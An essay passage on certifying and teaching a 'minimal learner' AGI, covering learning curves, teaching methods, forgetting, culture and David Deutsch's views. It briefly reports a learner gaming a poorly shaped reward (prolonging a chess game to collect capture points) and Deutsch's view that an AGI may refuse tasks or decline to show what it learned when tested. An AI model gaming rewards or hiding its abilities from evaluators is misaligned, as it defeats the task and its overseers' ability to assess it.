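The curves start with the same slope, so a test accurate only to within 0.05 couldn't reliably tell the machines apart for about the first 12 weeks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had earlier warned that a definition of intelligence doesn't guarantee a way to evaluate it. They would like engineers to have a definition first, then a feasible way to measure intelligence, and only then systems to certify, but measurement is the difficult step for minimal learners.

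Testers could compare two machines by watching their learning curves for longer. After 100 weeks the difference is plain, but the curves cover only the past. The better machine could get stuck the following week, and the worse one might only be on a plateau, as children sometimes are. By the time the evidence is good, the machine is no longer a beginner, though testers could apply the result to another copy of its starting state.

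Testers could also look for transfer between domains by teaching one copy of the machine chess and then bookkeeping, and another copy only bookkeeping. If the first copy needs 60 hours of bookkeeping lessons and the second needs 100, something useful carried over from chess. This is a better experiment than anyone could do with children, because the two copies are identical at the start. The result would be good evidence of accumulation, but weak evidence about subjects that nobody has tried. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, share Wang's worry about giving machines IQ tests, which sample only narrow abilities. A pupil who does well in three unrelated school subjects will probably manage a fourth, but a machine of a new design might not.

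A proof about the algorithm would remove the need to wait and see what the machine learns. Kenny notes that people had to find out by experiment that alcohol is what makes whisky intoxicating, whereas it is a conceptual truth that a round peg can fit into a round hole. A proof would make the machine's ability more like the peg's, since it could be established without experiment. But the best-known proofs are about Levin search, which is hopelessly slow, and AIXI, which is impossible to build. Because of the halting problem, no method can determine for every program whether it will ever reach a given level of skill. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, but they need assumptions about the world in which the machine will learn, as the no-free-lunch theorems showed. So a proof could establish that a machine will eventually learn a great deal in a certain kind of world, without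 establishing whether our world is of that kind or how long the learning would take.

When engineers switch on the first machine of a new design, then, calling it an AGI is partly a forecast. Nobody could know at that point whether the forecast is correct. If it is, and if Kenny is right about capacities, then what makes it correct is already in the machine.

### Raising a machine

Whether the forecast comes true depends on the teaching as well as the machine. Bieger and colleagues describe nine ways to teach a system. They think researchers often expect machines to learn with little or no teaching, like a child left alone in a library to work out how to read.

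| Method | Example | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic rewards | Points for capturing a chess piece | A response to rewards |
| Decomposition | Practising the parts of a task separately | Memory for one part while learning another |
| Simplification | Starting with an easy version | The ability to generalise to harder versions |
| Situation selection | Practising the positions that cause trouble | The ability to learn from practice |
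| Teleoperation | A tennis instructor moves the pupil's arm | The ability to repeat the movement alone |
| Demonstration | Watching an expert | The ability to match someone else's actions to its own |
| Coaching | Hearing what to do at each moment | Language, or some other code |
| Explanation | Hearing beforehand how to approach a task | Language, good memory and relevant knowledge |
| Cooperation | Young predators join a simple hunt | Enough skill to do part of the task |

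Explanation is probably the teaching method that adults use most, but a minimal learner can't benefit from it at first. Its teachers have to start with methods such as rewards and easy exercises, which convey much less, so its early education will be slow even if it is a very good learner.

Bieger and colleagues tried several of the methods on a simple program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The program had to find its way across a 15-by-15 grid, solve a small sliding puzzle, or do one after the other. Penalties for bad moves, or starting positions close to the goal, reduced the number of steps the program needed to learn perfect play. The researchers offer these results as illustrations and report that leaving the program alone is sometimes better. Badly chosen help can also teach the wrong lesson. For example, a chess player who gets too many points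 for captures may pass up a winning move to prolong the game and capture more pieces.

Teaching also takes time, and the tutor's time may be worth more than the learner's. Suppose a program takes 1,000 steps a second and needs a million steps, or about 17 minutes, to learn a task alone. A human tutor might reduce this to 10,000 steps, but if the tutor needs five seconds to respond to each step, the lessons will take almost 14 hours. Bieger and colleagues suggest using specialised programs as tutors. That looks more practical now than it did in 2014, since a chatbot can explain most school subjects. The time spent teaching also matters less if the makers can copy the machine afterwards.

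Peter Voss is trying to bring up a machine in this way. In *The Secret is Out*, he says that his company removed the hand-written call-centre rules from its commercial software and began to teach what remained as one would teach a child. The lessons roughly follow child development from the age of three, with examples and exercises tied to things the system can perceive. About half of his 12-person team write lessons and tests for it. He wants it to learn more independently as it "ages", until it can study from books largely unaided. The goal is a system that runs on a single ordinary computer and can learn any cognitive task a smart, educated remote worker could learn, with no more help, material or time than the worker would need.

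Voss says that his system has reached roughly the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old, after less than ten person-years of work and with no spending on cloud computing for training. The team is now working on the five-year-old level. He thinks that about 50 more people could finish the job in 18 to 24 months, and he sees no fundamental obstacles. These are his claims about his own product, in a text that also seeks a partner to back it, and he gives no test scores. Even if he is right about the present level, his forecast has the problem illustrated by the two learners in the table, since a system that resembles a four-year-old may not go on to resemble a ten-year-old.

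His system is also less minimal than it sounds. Its lessons start at the level of a three-year-old, so its makers had to supply some substitute for a child's first three years. Its teachers also design the lessons around what the system needs at each stage, so by the standard Voss set in 2002, some of its intelligence counts as theirs. His plan does reduce that help over time, and if the system ends up studying on its own, the objection will be much weaker.

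### Losing skills, and losing the ability to learn

Teaching in stages requires a learner that keeps what it learned in earlier stages. Ordinary neural networks are bad at this. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to a number and then to add two, and it soon lost the first skill. The network used the same parameters for both kinds of sum, so training on the new sums changed parameters that the old sums depended on. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference.

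A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024 by training a network on a long series of small tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. The later tasks were no harder than the earlier ones, but in one setup accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear method. A tester who stopped early would have seen the network learning well and missed the later decline.

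Dohare and colleagues found that a network can keep learning if a small fraction of its least useful units is continually reset to random values. This works because some units are always newly reset and ready to learn. But it mainly protects the network's ability to learn, and the network may still forget what it has already learned.

Newer work on language models has reduced forgetting. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts, then tested it on older general-knowledge questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when they adjusted all its parameters, but by only 11% when they adjusted just the few parts of a special memory that the new facts used most. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues showed a model a demonstration in its context window, then trained it to do the same thing without the demonstration. They report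 that one model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones, though a child learns far more skills than that before starting school. If this method works on a larger scale, it would answer part of the complaint that models don't retain what they learn in their context windows.

### The algorithm or the culture

Bieger and colleagues add that a well-taught system may need less potential intelligence to reach a given level. An educated machine's abilities could therefore come from a good learning algorithm or from good teaching, and the same is true of people.

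Some writers think that humans have a general learning algorithm that can turn almost any experience into competence. Others think the algorithm is nothing special and that people are general because they learn from a broad range of data, most of it culture, meaning the tools, methods and ideas that earlier generations worked out. The first group sees the moon landing as evidence that a brain that evolved in Africa can solve problems our ancestors never faced. The second group points out that the Americans relied heavily on German engineers who had already built rockets.

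In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues for the importance of culture and describes European explorers who starved in places where other people lived well. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in central Australia and tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local people ate. They didn't prepare it as the local people did, so it probably poisoned them slowly, and both men died. They had whatever learning algorithm humans have, as well as a European education, but they lacked the local culture's knowledge of how to prepare nardoo.

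But culture isn't enough either, because acquiring language also depends on something in the learner. The chimpanzee Washoe grew up among people who signed to her every day and learned many signs, but she never came close to a child's command of language. In Nicaragua, deaf children who came together in new schools around 1980 developed a sign language that no adult had taught them.

In a 2007 study in *Science* by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but much better on tests of social skills such as learning from a demonstration. Perhaps the human learning algorithm is special because it is good at absorbing culture. That would explain why both sides of the debate have such good examples.

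If adults get most of their general intelligence from culture, the newborn has less claim to be generally intelligent, because she hasn't received that culture yet. The same would apply to the minimal learner. Its ability to learn from culture would still be unusual and valuable, since a chimpanzee can live among people for years without absorbing much of theirs. But its potential would depend on having a culture to learn from, just as the made-up machine's chance of learning to read depended on the home.

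A defender could reply that people created the culture, but that took a very large number of them many thousands of years, and no single newborn could repeat it in a lifetime. It might be more accurate to say that humanity is generally intelligent and that each newborn is equipped to join in. Language models provide evidence for both sides. A fairly simple training method produced competence in many subjects once the data were broad enough, which supports the view that breadth matters most. But the models needed vastly more words than a child does, so the child's algorithm must be contributing something. Sutskever's eager 15-year-old would not settle the question, because a 15-year-old has already learned a lot from the surrounding culture.

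### A person with a history

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that culture can also prevent people from using the intelligence they have. Our ancestors made clothes and campfires before anatomically modern humans existed, which he takes to show that their brains could already create knowledge. But almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. He thinks their cultures trained children to conform so thoroughly that, as adults, they could no longer imagine doing anything new. He infers this mostly from the lack of progress, though there may instead have been too few people to produce and preserve many inventions. Deutsch replies that population size has never been the most important factor, and gives ancient Athens as his example.

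For Deutsch, general intelligence is the ability to create explanations by guessing and then criticising the guesses. He thinks children must be very good at this, because they have to guess what other people mean to learn a language. That supports counting a child as generally intelligent. But he also says that prehistoric people were "barely people", even those with fully human brains and mental potential, which sounds more like the acorn objection. He doesn't say which remark would apply to a machine on its first day.

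Deutsch regards an AGI as a person, and thinks making one is much more like raising a child than like other programming. In his view, an AGI has no fixed function to test. It could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, or invent a different game halfway through. He thinks a stream of external rewards and punishments would be "poison" to it, so he would presumably reject the first of Bieger and colleagues' nine methods, at least as the main one. He also expects testing an AGI during its creation to be counterproductive, and possibly immoral.

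This makes certification even harder. If an AGI can decline to show what it has learned, a flat learning curve may mean only that it isn't interested. Deutsch also says that, without running an AGI, nobody can prove from its initial state what it will never think. If testers found such a proof for a machine, they could rule it out as an AGI in his sense, but failing to find one wouldn't show that the machine is an AGI.

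Deutsch does accept a system's story as evidence of general intelligence, meaning its history of choosing what to care about and of solving problems. "How do we know that people are general intelligences? By telling their story," he says in a comment quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He agreed that he would be convinced by a test Altman had proposed, in which a future model, GPT-8, solves quantum gravity and explains why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. A minimal learner has no such story on its first day, so it couldn't convince him yet, even if it had everything it needed to begin one.
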